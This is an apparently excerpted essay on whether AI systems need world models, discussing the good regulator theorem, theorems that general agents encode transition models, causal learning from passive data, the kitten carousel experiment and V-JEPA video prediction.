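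In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a scale on which Jacob Andreas of MIT ranks models by the questions they can help answer. A map of the solar system can show which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system, can also show where the planets will be tomorrow. It takes a simulator to show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun became 5% heavier. An orrery is misleading about interventions, because holding Mars still jams the gears and stops the Earth too.

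The weather simulator is a problem for premise 1. It does not act, so it cannot predict the consequences of its own actions. But forecasters can raise the sea temperature in the simulation and see what follows, so it can predict the effects of interventions it could never carry out. If the phrase "one's own actions" excludes the simulator, then the programs behind the daily forecast contain no model of the weather, which is hard to believe. If the phrase applies only to systems that act, the simulator meets the requirement without ever having acted. The simulator does need a user, as do all the models on Andreas's scale. Mitchell asks what plays the user's role inside a brain or a neural network, and considers the question still poorly understood.

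In a simple thermostat, a metal strip bends as the temperature changes and switches the boiler on or off. The strip represents one fact about the room. The thermostat makes full use of that fact but contains no prediction that heating will warm the room. If an electrician mistakenly wired it to an air conditioner, it would cool a cold room indefinitely.

The person who has only read about a city is the most like a language model. Someone who has studied maps and guidebooks of Lisbon can work out where a street leads and which way to go if a bridge is closed, though they will probably misjudge the hills. They have a rough transition model of a city they have never visited. A defender of premise 3 can fairly answer that this reader has spent years walking around other places. The example therefore shows that someone can model a particular city without acting in it, but leaves open whether a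 learner that had never acted anywhere could do the same.

### The good regulator theorem

Premise 2 would need much less evidence if mathematics guaranteed that every successful controller contains a model. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to have proved something close to this. They concluded as a corollary that, to regulate successfully and efficiently for survival, a brain must learn by forming models of its environment. Writers still cite the theorem to support such claims. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) denies that the theorem bears on consciousness but accepts that regulation requires an internal model, and gives the thermostat as an example.

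The proof is short. An event s happens in the system, the regulator responds with an action r, and the two together determine an outcome z. The probabilities of the events are fixed. A regulator counts as good if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same. If a regulator sometimes responds to the same event with actions that lead to different outcomes, shifting some probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one would lower the entropy. The best possible regulator's responses to a given event must therefore all lead to the same outcome. We can then keep one response to each event and drop the others without changing the entropy. This leaves a function, h, from events to actions, and Conant and Ashby call a regulator with such a function a model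 of the system.

But a function can have the same value everywhere. Suppose the wind blows through the house on half of all days and slams the bedroom door unless an automatic bolt holds it. Without the bolt, the door slams half the time, and the outcome has an entropy of one bit. Bolting the door only on windy days reduces the entropy to zero, and so does bolting it every day. A device that always bolts the door is therefore a good regulator, and its actions are a function of the weather, but it contains no information about the weather. Conant and Ashby claim in their abstract that the regulator must be "isomorphic" with the system, which normally means a one-to-one correspondence, but their proof doesn't establish one.

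Conant and Ashby acknowledge that the theorem also does not cover every good regulator. A device that always bolted the door on windy days and tossed a coin on calm ones would do equally well, but it would have no fixed response to calm weather. They dismiss such regulators as unnecessarily complex.

Low entropy is also a strange standard for survival, since a dead animal's temperature is very regular. In the comments on John Wentworth's post *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, one reader imagines a regulator that does nothing while the streets reliably fill with rubbish. Because the outcome is always the same, the regulator counts as "good". Another reader replies that Conant and Ashby only meant good at keeping things regular. That is a fair defence of their definition, but it weakens their corollary about brains, because regularity alone doesn't keep an animal alive.

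Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version that covers every regulator. They count a regulator as successful if, from some starting point, it and its environment stay within an acceptable set of states forever. An observer can always attribute beliefs to such a regulator. For each of the regulator's internal states, the observer lists the environment states that can occur alongside it while both stay within the acceptable set, and treats that list as the regulator's belief about the environment. These beliefs change consistently as the regulator acts and receives signals.

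Virgo and colleagues use a doorstop to show how little a regulator needs in order to have a model. A doorstop has only one state, so an observer can attribute only one belief to it, roughly that the door is somewhere acceptable. That belief never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues accept that a regulator's model may be trivial, and hold that it belongs to the observer as much as to the regulator.

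Wentworth's repair of the theorem reaches a stronger conclusion from stronger assumptions, according to a summary in the same comments. It assumes that the regulator must store information before it learns which task it will face, and that every difference in the system matters to the best choice of action. The regulator then has to store everything its data reveal about the system. The door bolt has only one task and can do it without storing anything. So a varied set of tasks can force a system to have a model even when success at a single task does not. Richens and colleagues develop this idea in a theorem about agents with many goals.

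### Knowing as predicting experience

Sutton's lecture slides, *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, give a more general reason for linking world models to action. Sutton argues that an agent receives information only through its sensors and affects the world only through its actions, so everything it knows about the world is a fact about its experience. He summarises this as "to know is to predict experience", where experience means the agent's sensations and actions. On this view, a state is a summary of past experience that helps to predict and control future experience, and it does not refer to objects outside the agent. For the vacuum cleaner, "the bedroom door is shut" becomes something like "moving right from here will be followed by a signal from the bumper".

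The conclusion does not follow. Astronomers rely on the light that reaches their instruments, but they still learn about distant stars. The thesis is stronger as advice on building machines, because a robot can check a prediction about its own bumper without help, whereas someone else has to check the database entry "bedroom door: shut". Sutton concedes that there is "quite a gap" between predictions like the robot's and facts such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris.

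Sutton also considers the objection that some knowledge is built in. He replies that this is true but irrelevant, because he claims that all knowledge is about experience, however the agent acquired it. A robot built with correct predictions about its bumper would therefore know the house by his standard. A language model that runs commands on a computer and correctly predicts their output would likewise know the computer, even if it learned to predict from manuals. The thesis supports premise 1 but not premise 3.

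### What "genuine" adds

Calling a world model "genuine" could mean that it is accurate, that the system uses it, that its scope is wide, or that it has the right origin. Accuracy, use and scope all come in degrees, and researchers can measure them. Accuracy is the easiest to measure but not always the most important, since a collision-avoidance controller planned about equally well with more and less accurate world models.

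Scope is the range of situations in which a world model works. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) illustrates it with astronomy. Kepler's laws accurately predicted where the planets would appear, while Newton's also applied to cannonballs and tides. Li and colleagues call a world model "local" if it works only on some inputs, and they speculate that this is the best researchers can hope for in general-purpose systems. A language model might have a good model of chess and a poor one of plumbing, so whether it has a world model depends on the subject.

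Requiring a world model to have a particular origin is a different kind of criterion. Suppose one robot vacuum cleaner learns the layout of a house by bumping into doors for a month, and the manufacturer copies its network into a second machine that has never moved. The second machine makes the same predictions and finds the same routes, and interventions on its network have the same effects. If a world model has to come from the system's own actions, only the first machine has one, even though no test of what the machines can do would distinguish them. Anyone may define the term that way, but, as Patel objected, the first conclusion would then only describe how developers had trained language models.

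A defender of the definition could reply that the copy inherits the original's history, since its contents came from a machine that did act. That is reasonable, but the contents of books also came from people who acted. Writing a book does lose a great deal that copying a network would preserve. Experiments can test how much a reader is able to recover, and how accurately.

A model's origin is still useful as evidence. A robot that has driven through every doorway has had its mistakes there corrected, so its owner has a reason to trust it in those doorways. Origin may also matter to premise 5, because some philosophers think that what a representation is about depends on its history. In premise 1, however, "genuine world model" is best taken to mean a transition model that the system uses, with its accuracy and scope measured for a named subject. Under this definition, premise 3 could be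 false. This definition also sets a harder test than finding a representation of the pieces' positions inside Othello-GPT, a network trained on records of Othello games, because that is only a state representation.

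## Whether pursuing goals requires a world model

According to Premise 2, agents whose success or survival depends on outcomes acquire transition models. The good regulator theorem gives this premise little support, because a door bolt that never moves can count as a good regulator. A newer theorem connects success with a transition model, at least for agents that can pursue a wide range of goals. It challenges a well-known view in robotics that intelligent behaviour doesn't need a model.

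### Brooks's case against models

In *Intelligence Without Representation*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1991) objected to robots that first build an internal description of their surroundings and then use it to plan. His own robots ran several simple control systems in parallel, each of which sensed and acted on the world directly. For example, one might turn the robot away from obstacles while another drove it towards open space. Brooks reported that these robots worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. He held that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look at a door doesn't need a stored record of whether the door is open, and the record might be out of date.

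Critics thought Brooks rejected every kind of representation, but he later denied this. A 2020 retrospective, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes him as allowing "representations which are partial models of the world".

Looking at the world is a good substitute for a state representation but a much poorer one for a transition model, because a robot can see where it is but not what its next move will do. This may not matter for a robot with a few fixed habits, but it matters more for one that has to choose between two long plans before trying either.

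### Environment, goals and failure rate

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that face such choices. It assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. The robot vacuum cleaner's three-room house meets these conditions if both doors are wedged open. If a door could shut, the house would not qualify, because the robot could not reopen the door.

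The simplest goal is to reach some state now, at the next step, or eventually. A longer goal puts several of these in order, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals. "Reach the kitchen, then the bedroom, then the hall" has depth 3. A goal can also include alternatives. For instance, a maintenance robot's goal may be either to repair a machine through a series of steps or to find an engineer.

The agent's policy takes in the goal and everything that has happened so far, and returns an action. Its failure rate, δ, compares it with the best possible agent:

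P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(best possible agent achieves it)

If the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 45% of the time. The theorem requires this for every goal up to depth n. It assumes nothing about the agent's internal workings or training.

### The error bound

Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy alone determines an estimate P̂ with

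|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the bound at depth 11 is √(0.5/9), or about 0.24. The estimate could then be anything from 0.26 to 0.74, which is too imprecise to be much of a model. At depth 101, the bound is √(0.5/90), or about 0.075, so the estimate must lie between 0.43 and 0.57.

Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9 has only a tenth of the best possible agent's chance of success, but if it maintains that ratio on goals up to depth 901, the bound is again 0.075. This is because it is hard to achieve even a tenth of the best possible success rate on very long goals without knowing a lot about the environment.

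The bound is much less useful for rare events. If a transition happens once in a hundred attempts, then at depth 101 and δ = 0.1 the bound is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent could therefore treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard, which is a serious problem if the event is dangerous, such as a fall down the stairs.

### Reading a model from choices

The proof gives a procedure for extracting the estimate. Suppose an investigator wants to know how often "right" takes the robot from the hall to the bedroom, and the true probability is 0.9. She gives the robot an either-or goal:

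- Move left first. Then try "right" from the hall ten times, and reach the bedroom at most k times.
- Move right first. Then try "right" from the hall ten times, and reach the bedroom more than k times.

The first move commits the robot to one of the options but doesn't affect the chances of success, because the robot has unlimited time to return to the hall before each attempt. With k at 8, the first option has a 26% chance of success and the second 74%, so the best first move is to go right. With k at 9, the chances are 65% and 35%, so the best first move is to go left. The investigator raises k from 0 until the robot switches from right to left. It switches at 9, and dividing 9 by the 10 attempts gives an estimate of 0.9. She can repeat this for every transition in the house without watching any of the attempts or opening the robot.

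A robot with a failure rate of 10% would have to switch at the same point, because 35% is less than nine-tenths of 65%. With a failure rate of 50%, the robot could still choose right when k is 9, because 35% is more than half of 65%. The investigator would then estimate the probability as 1. More attempts give a finer estimate but require a deeper goal. Each attempt adds two sub-goals, so a goal with ten attempts and the opening move has a depth of 21.

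These goals nearly require the robot to report the probability directly. A robot that cleans and fetches very well might do badly on them, and it would then not count as a general agent in the theorem's sense. But ordinary tasks can involve the same kind of choice. A maintenance robot that chooses well between attempting a repair and calling an engineer, across many machines and buildings, needs some idea of how likely each plan is to work. If one plan is nearly always much better, the robot's choices reveal far less about those probabilities.

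The theorem also leaves open whether the robot plans with the model, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. They prove only that the policy encodes a world model. In principle, the policy could be an enormous lookup table that lists the right first move for every goal. The investigator could work out the transition probabilities from the table, although nothing in it would resemble a map of the house. If a world model must be a transition model that the system uses, the theorem therefore shows only that the robot has a transition model.

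Richens and colleagues warn that altering a network's representations to test whether it uses them risks circular reasoning, since a network that responds sensibly to such changes already behaves as if it had a causal model. The worry seems overstated, because researchers can observe how the network responds and don't have to assume it.

### Agents that seek only immediate results

The bound applies only at a depth of 2 or more. Richens and colleagues prove separately that an agent can be perfect at goals concerning only the next step without its policy revealing any transition probability, even roughly.

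Suppose the robot is in the hall and its goal is to be in the bedroom one step later. "Right" is optimal whether it works 90% or 20% of the time, as long as "left" is no better. The robot's choice shows at most that no other action has a higher chance of success. If both actions have the same effects, either choice is optimal and reveals nothing.

This result limits premise 2 considerably. If each outcome arrived immediately and nothing later depended on it, an animal or program could depend on outcomes at every moment and still need only a ranking of its actions. The result fits Sutton's view that reward alone mostly teaches an agent which actions work. It does not show that short-sighted agents lack world models, since an agent may know more than its tasks require.

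### The experiment

Real agents rarely keep to one failure rate on every goal, so Richens and colleagues also tested what happens when an agent violates this assumption. They generated an environment at random, with 20 states and five actions, and limited each action to at most five possible outcomes. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of experience. The researchers then applied a simplified version of the either-or procedure. This table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities for some of the agents:

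| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Goals up to depth 50 | Goals up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Each action has at most five possible outcomes, so their average probability is at least 0.2. An error of 0.17 is therefore large, and an error of 0.03 is fairly small. Deeper goals halved the error for the most experienced agents but barely reduced it for the least experienced, presumably because those agents were themselves wrong about the environment.

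At every depth, the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem provided no guarantee for them. The procedure still worked because their average failure rate was low. As the agents became able to handle deeper goals, the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, which is about the rate the theorem suggests. This makes the result more relevant to real systems, which also tend to do well on average but fail badly at a few things.

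However, every agent in the experiment was designed to have a world model. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them, and the researchers recovered those estimates from its choices. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a world model from an agent that has one, but it does not test whether an agent built without one, like Brooks's robots, acquires one by becoming competent.

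The agents also learned their models before they had any goals, by moving at random and recording what followed. They needed to observe the consequences of actions, but they didn't need reward, success or failure.

### Causal models and changed environments

A year earlier, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) had proved a related theorem about agents that face changes in their environment, called interventions, instead of new goals. The agent learns which intervention has occurred but can't practise in the changed environment. The paper's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. To keep making good decisions there, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms.

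The owner's lamp and bedroom door show why such an agent needs to know about causes. The lamp is on and the door is open only while she is at home. Suppose a device sees only the lamp and scores a point for correctly guessing whether the door is open. Normally it should guess "open" when the lamp is on. If it learns that a timer now controls the lamp, it should ignore the lamp, because the lamp doesn't affect the door. A device that had learned only that the lamp and door are correlated would have no basis for deciding whether to change its guess.

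An investigator can again work out probabilities from the point at which a choice changes. Suppose the owner is at home 60% of the time and the timer controls the lamp, so the best guess is always "open". The investigator tells the device that, with probability q, somebody will force the door shut. The door is then open with probability (1 − q) · 0.6. This falls below one half when q exceeds one in six, so the device should switch to "shut" at that point, and the investigator can calculate the 60% from the value of q at which it switches.

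Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all such tasks, the best decisions under a large enough set of changes determine the complete causal model of everything that affects the score. Slightly worse decisions determine an approximate model, which may leave out weak causes. Conversely, an agent with the causal model can work out good decisions after any of these changes.

An agent needs more knowledge to cope with changes to its environment than to pursue new goals. If the lamp and the door always change in the same time step, a transition model can predict both without specifying whether one affects the other. Richens and colleagues point out that such a model is enough to pursue new goals in an unchanged house, but not to cope with every change to the house.

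The causal theorem makes strong assumptions, however. The agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, and its decision must not affect the environment. The second assumption holds for a guess or a diagnosis but not for a robot's movements. Richens and Everitt expect that they could drop it, since it mainly simplifies their proof. Until someone does, the theorem does not cover the agents in premise 2, which face the consequences of their own actions.

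### Chance, hidden states and simpler goals

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) first extends the theorem about goals to agents that can choose at random. These agents must still encode a model if their failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that settled every either-or question by tossing a coin could always have at least half the best possible chance of success, while its choices would reveal nothing. Allowing random choices also weakens the guarantee. For a transition that happens half the time, with δ = 0.1 and depth 101, the error bound rises from 0.075 to about 0.12.

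Cifuentes then allows the agent to see the state imperfectly or not at all. Suppose all three rooms look identical to the robot vacuum cleaner. It can still meet the either-or goals as well as possible by choosing its first move and then wandering at random, because it will eventually try "right" from the hall ten times. Only the first move requires knowledge, so the robot must encode how often "right" works from the hall, even though it can never tell that it is in the hall or that it has met the goal.

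This depends on stating the goals in terms of the rooms. Cifuentes notes that if the goals concern only the robot's sensor readings, a perfect agent need not know the underlying environment. Sutton holds that all knowledge is about experience, so goals about sensor readings fit his view better, but the extension gives no guarantee for them. The result might also fail if the robot had to hurry, since wandering at random is slow.

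Cifuentes also answers part of the complaint that the goals are contrived. For agents that do not randomise, goals with two alternatives are enough, such as reaching the bedroom 22 times in a row or failing once. If "right" works 90% of the time, the probability is 0.109 for 21 successes in a row, 0.098 for 22, and 0.1 for a single failure. A perfect agent would therefore prefer 21 successes to one failure, and one failure to 22 successes. Those two choices show that P is between 0.897 and 0.901.

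### Models of part of an environment

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an imperfect agent can't be equally good at every goal if it always chooses the same action for a given state and goal. For any failure rate below 1, there is a deep enough goal on which the agent does worse. Small losses can multiply over many steps. If an agent is 95% as likely as the best agent to succeed at each of 45 independent steps, it is only about a tenth as likely to complete them all. The theorem of Richens and colleagues guarantees a world model of any desired accuracy if the agent keeps a fixed failure rate on deep enough goals, but these agents can't keep the rate fixed over all goals.

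Lu and colleagues therefore check one transition at a time. They set goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition, and test whether the agent's choices are consistent with a low failure rate. If they are, those choices determine an estimate whose error is at most roughly proportional to 1/n plus δ. In one comparison at n = 100, this bound was 0.67 percentage points, while the earlier theorem's was 5.31.

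Lu and colleagues also tried the method in a maze with 625 states. They placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the check, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent consistently took nearly optimal routes to the key and the door, but it often got stuck in loops when it had to reach the pen and paper. An agent can have a good model of the steps that one task depends on and a poor model of the rest. Their everyday example is a web task that depends on one step, such as logging in or submitting a checkout form.

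The check, however, requires the investigator to already know a transition's true probability or have a good estimate of it, because a transition passes only if that probability lies within the range that the agent's choices imply. The accuracy of the estimates that pass is therefore much less surprising. The method could be useful for auditing an agent in a simulator, but it is weak evidence about what agents learn in environments where nobody has measured these probabilities.

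### Competence and training

The theorem about goals starts from agents that succeed at many long tasks, whereas premise 2 starts from agents that depend on outcomes. A moth that circles a lamp depends on outcomes as much as any animal, but it may get by on a few fixed responses, and the theorem doesn't imply that it has a world model. Richens and colleagues mention the risk of death as one reason an animal might have to succeed at the first attempt, but their proof doesn't use it.

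The proof holds regardless of how an agent became competent. It would apply to an agent that learned by trial and error, to a copy of that agent's network in a machine that had never moved, and to a language model trained on text. If a language model could pursue a wide range of long goals in some environment with a low enough failure rate, its policy would encode a transition model of that environment. Someone who accepts that language models have this competence can therefore defend the first conclusion only by arguing that they do not use the transition model they encode, or by defining "genuine" to require the right origin.

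Nobody has shown that a language model meets the theorem's conditions in an environment of realistic size. A company's computer network, for example, changes over time, and no agent sees all of it. The version of the theorem for single transitions is more likely to apply. An agent that reliably gets through a login page, from many starting points and for many purposes, probably encodes what that page does, but it may still be badly wrong about the company's accounts.

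The theorem supports a contrast between agents that are competent at many long tasks and agents that are not, whereas premise 2 was meant to contrast agents that learn from outcomes with language models. The theorem gives no reason to think that learning from outcomes is the only way to become competent, but it does imply that an agent must get information about its environment from somewhere. Similarly, Richens and Everitt point out that no training method can give an agent a causal model if its training data fit several different ones. A defender of premise 3 therefore needs to show that data about other people's actions leave out something that an agent could learn by acting itself.

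## Learning by watching and learning by acting

The difference between cause and correlation is the best candidate for something that only acting can teach. In the robot's house, the lamp and the bedroom door always changed together, although neither affected the other. A longer record of the same kind would not have revealed this. If text were data of that kind, a mathematical argument would support premise 3.

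### The barometer and the storm

Suppose air pressure is low on 20% of days. Storms follow on 70% of low-pressure days and on 5% of other days. A barometer reads "low" on 95% of low-pressure days and, by mistake, on 5% of other days. A learner receives a long record with two columns, the barometer's reading and whether there was a storm.

The needle points to "low" on 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 23% of days. On 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 13.5% of days, it points to "low" and a storm follows. So

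P(storm | needle low) = 0.135 / 0.23 ≈ 0.59

Now suppose somebody pushes the needle to "low" on days picked at random. This doesn't change the air pressure, so storms are as common as on any other day:

P(storm | do(needle low)) = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.18

The first probability is useful for deciding whether to take a coat, but it gives the wrong answer about whether holding the needle at "fair" would prevent a storm.

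The learner can't get the second number from the two columns, because the record could be exactly the same if the needle caused storms, and then pushing the needle to "low" would bring a storm 59% of the time. Adding a third column for air pressure isn't enough, because the same three columns would also fit a world in which the needle changed the pressure. If the learner already knows that pressure moves the needle, and that nothing else affects both the needle and the weather, it can work out the 18%. The pattern of the data reveals the causes only in a few special cases.

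The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts such questions into a hierarchy with three levels:

| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How likely is a storm when the needle points to "low"? | 59% |
| Intervention | How likely is a storm if somebody pushes the needle to "low"? | 18% |
| Counterfactual | Yesterday the needle pointed to "low" and there was a storm. Would there have been one if somebody had held the needle at "fair"? | Certainly |

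The last answer is certain because the storm did happen and the needle did not help cause it. In general, data at one level do not determine the answers at a higher one. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes Pearl's argument that a machine learning system that optimises any property of observed data, while "making no reference to the world outside the data", stays at the level of association.

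Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, list trouble telling correlation from causation as one weakness of learning from observation. Ma and Narayanan (2026) go further in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, holding that an agent comes to understand causes only by acting and getting feedback from its environment, though they don't think intelligence needs a body.

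### Text as a record of experiments

A weather log contains only observations. A diary in which a child pushes a barometer's needle to "low" and the afternoon stays sunny records an intervention, no matter who reads it. Lampinen and colleagues make the same point about scientific papers, whose experimental data do not become observational when we read the paper instead of writing it. The internet also contains many accounts of less formal experiments, such as programmers' reports of what happened when they changed one line of code.

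Zhu explains that next-token prediction can draw on such text in several ways. One example is the passage "The car wouldn't start. Amir charged the battery, and the engine started." A network learns a policy when it learns to predict from the first sentence that Amir charged the battery, and a transition model when it learns to predict that the engine then started. If a text gives the outcome first, the network can learn to infer the action from it.

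However, a report of an action isn't always a report of an experiment. Suppose doctors give a strong drug mainly to patients who are already dying. Their case notes will show many deaths after the drug, even if it helps. The patients' condition influenced both the treatment and the outcome, just as air pressure influenced both a barometer's needle and the weather. A reader can still estimate the drug's effect if the notes describe how ill each patient was, or if a trial assigned the drug at random and the report mentions it. Pearl's argument therefore applies wherever the text leaves out why people acted as they did, but it doesn't establish premise 3 for text in general.

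### Learning to experiment from someone else's records

Lampinen and colleagues tested how much a learner can learn from records of another agent's experiments. Their simplest environment has five variables, A to E, which affect each other in a new way in every episode. An expert program sets each variable in turn to a high or low value and observes the effect on the others. It then receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chooses the best intervention. The learner was a network trained to predict the expert's next action. It never acted or received a reward during training.

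In the training episodes, D never affected E, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated. In the test episodes, D was on the strongest causal route to E. The learner now carried out its own experiments, and its rewards were close to the best possible. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whatever produced the highest value of E or picking the variable most strongly correlated with E. In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The learner tested each of those five once and left the others alone, even when that combination of variables had never come up in training.

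The learner did much worse when the researchers took away the experiments and let it only watch each new system, even on the kinds of system it had trained on. It also needed to train on a wide variety of causal structures. The main experiment drew on 1,277 possible structures for training. With 428 the learner generalised less well, and with 195 it did poorly.

The learner thus learned from passive data how to discover causes, but it had to act to discover the causes in a new system. This is evidence against premise 3 as a claim about training. It doesn't affect the barometer argument, since somebody still has to push the needle. Ma and Narayanan's demand for interaction also still stands if it concerns what a system can do in use rather than how it learned. The conditions were favourable, though, because the expert tested everything relevant and had no hidden reasons for its actions, which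 is rarely true of people who write on the internet.

Explanations in words can make up for some missing experiments. In another task, the learner had to pick the right object from a group. During training, the right object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the learner could not tell from the outcomes which feature mattered. The researchers also trained the learner to predict a sentence explaining each choice. When the three features later pointed to different objects, learners trained on sentences about shape chose by shape, and those trained on sentences about texture chose by texture. Somebody had to know the answer to write the sentences, so this method passes on existing causal knowledge rather than discovering new knowledge.

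The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight language model trained only to predict the next token. In a text game, it could change one feature of an object, choose that object, and learn whether this earned a reward. It then had to use the results to choose among three new objects. The prompt contained four example games in which only two of the three features mattered. The model could still solve games that depended on the third, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had picked the best of ten prompts by testing them on games about the two familiar features, and the model had few moves to choose from. The result is modest, but it shows a model trained on text learning a cause from its own experiment.

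### The kitten carousel

The best-known experiment on whether watching is enough for learning used kittens. In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in pairs. Most were kept in the dark except for three hours a day in a small carousel with striped walls. As one kitten in each pair walked, it turned the carousel and carried the other along in a gondola. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten's steps changed what it saw. The active kittens later put out their paws when approaching a surface and avoided the deep side of a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass over an apparent drop. The passive kittens did not put out their paws, and they stepped onto either side of the cliff about equally often.

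People often cite Held and Hein's kitten experiment as proof that perception depends on action, but later researchers questioned that reading. The main tests all required movement, so the passive kittens may have seen depth without being able to use it to guide their legs. They may also have stopped paying attention. Richard Walk and colleagues found that kittens that couldn't walk about still learned to avoid the deep side if they had something interesting to watch, such as moving toy cars. Held and Hein's passive kittens behaved normally after two days of moving freely in a lit room, so either they learned very quickly by acting or they had already learned a good deal by watching.

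The passive kitten was also worse off than someone who reads about an experiment. The reader is told what the experimenter did, but the kitten saw the walls appear to move and had no information about the other kitten's steps, which caused the motion.

### Prediction from video

A network trained on internet video is in roughly the passive kitten's position, because most such video shows what happened without recording anybody's motor commands. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, nevertheless argues that machines should learn about the world largely by observation. Like Sutton, he thinks that AI relies too heavily on language, but he wants machines to learn most of what is missing through prediction and much less through reward. The network predicts a hidden part of a video, and training compares its prediction with the actual footage, so the training signal is neither approval nor reward.

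LeCun, Dupoux and Malik's argument is partly about efficiency. Trial and error takes a huge number of attempts, and a body with 200 or 300 independent ways to move has far too many combinations to try. An agent that has learned by watching starts with a compact description of its surroundings and some idea of what usually happens next. *VJEPA* (2026) summarises LeCun's proposal as one in which an agent learns predictions at several levels of detail and over several time scales, and can use them to plan without a separate model of reward.

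LeCun's design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A network that predicts every pixel has to deal with details that nobody could predict, such as the position of each leaf on a tree. A JEPA instead predicts a representation of the hidden part, which can leave out the leaves and keep the path of a ball. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained such a network to minimise

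| P(E(x), m) − E′(y) |

Here y is a video, x is the same video with patches missing, and m gives the positions of the missing patches. The encoder E turns a video into a representation, and the predictor P estimates the representation of the missing patches. E′, a slowly changing copy of E, provides the target. Using this copy helps prevent a trivial solution in which the encoder gives every video the same representation and the error is always zero.

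The training data included more than a million hours of video. With a small classifier added, the network could predict what a cook would do one second later. The right action was among its top five predictions about 40% of the time, a 44% improvement on the best earlier system. It was less accurate when predicting further ahead. But predicting what a cook will do is at Pearl's first level, and Assran and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions at this stage don't directly account for the causal effects of an agent's actions.

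They therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with the arm's movements. They used failed attempts as well as successful ones, and no rewards. To carry out a task, the robot receives a picture of the goal. It searches for actions whose predicted result is close to that picture, performs the first one, looks again and makes a new plan. The researchers tried it in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a system that learns by imitation:

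| Task | V-JEPA 2 with robot data | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

These numbers are rough. The robot was better at picking up and placing an object than at grasping one, even though picking up an object includes grasping it. This may be chance, or the two extra pictures of intermediate steps provided for the longer task may have helped. The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand to find one that worked well.

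Even so, training included about 16,000 hours of watching for every hour of robot data, which favours LeCun's view that most learning can come from observation. The robot data also differs from what Sutton has in mind, because people steered the arm by remote control and the network never acted during training. Like the learner in the five-variable experiment, it learned what actions do from a record of somebody else's choices.

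*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), a successor from October 2026, relies much more on such records. It again uses a frozen video encoder, but its predictor learned from 6,692 hours of activity by 12 kinds of robot, over 100 times as much as V-JEPA 2 had. Given only a picture of the finished task, the largest model succeeded in 67% of attempts to grasp an object, 50% of attempts to lift one and 27% of attempts to pick one up and place it. The last figure is lower than V-JEPA 2's, but this robot had no pictures of intermediate steps.

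The order in which abilities appeared may be more informative. In simulated kitchens, models could move the arm to a given position after about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training, and could do it while holding an object after about three times as many. They began to get round obstacles at about 10²¹ operations, but none could push an object towards a target until about 10²². So the models needed far less training to learn how actions affect the arm than to learn how they affect other objects. Planning also depended on how far ahead the models had practised predicting. When they had practised only two steps ahead, small models often beat large ones at getting round an obstacle. After practice on ten steps, performance improved steadily with more training.

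Other work also suggests that recorded actions matter. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that JEPA models support planning because they predict representations instead of pixels and take actions as input. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) also uses a frozen video encoder, but trains a second network to choose actions alongside the one that predicts the future.

Most of these planners fall short of a full transition model because they predict a single future for each action. If a gripper slips one time in ten, a robot may need to know that before it lifts a glass. *VJEPA* proposes a version that predicts probabilities, but according to *From Generation to Simulation*, the evidence for it so far consists of theory and toy experiments.

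### Surprise without new weights

Sutton complained to Patel that unexpected events do not change a language model. This is true of the model's weights, but its predictions can change because they depend on everything in the context window, the text the model can take into account at one time.

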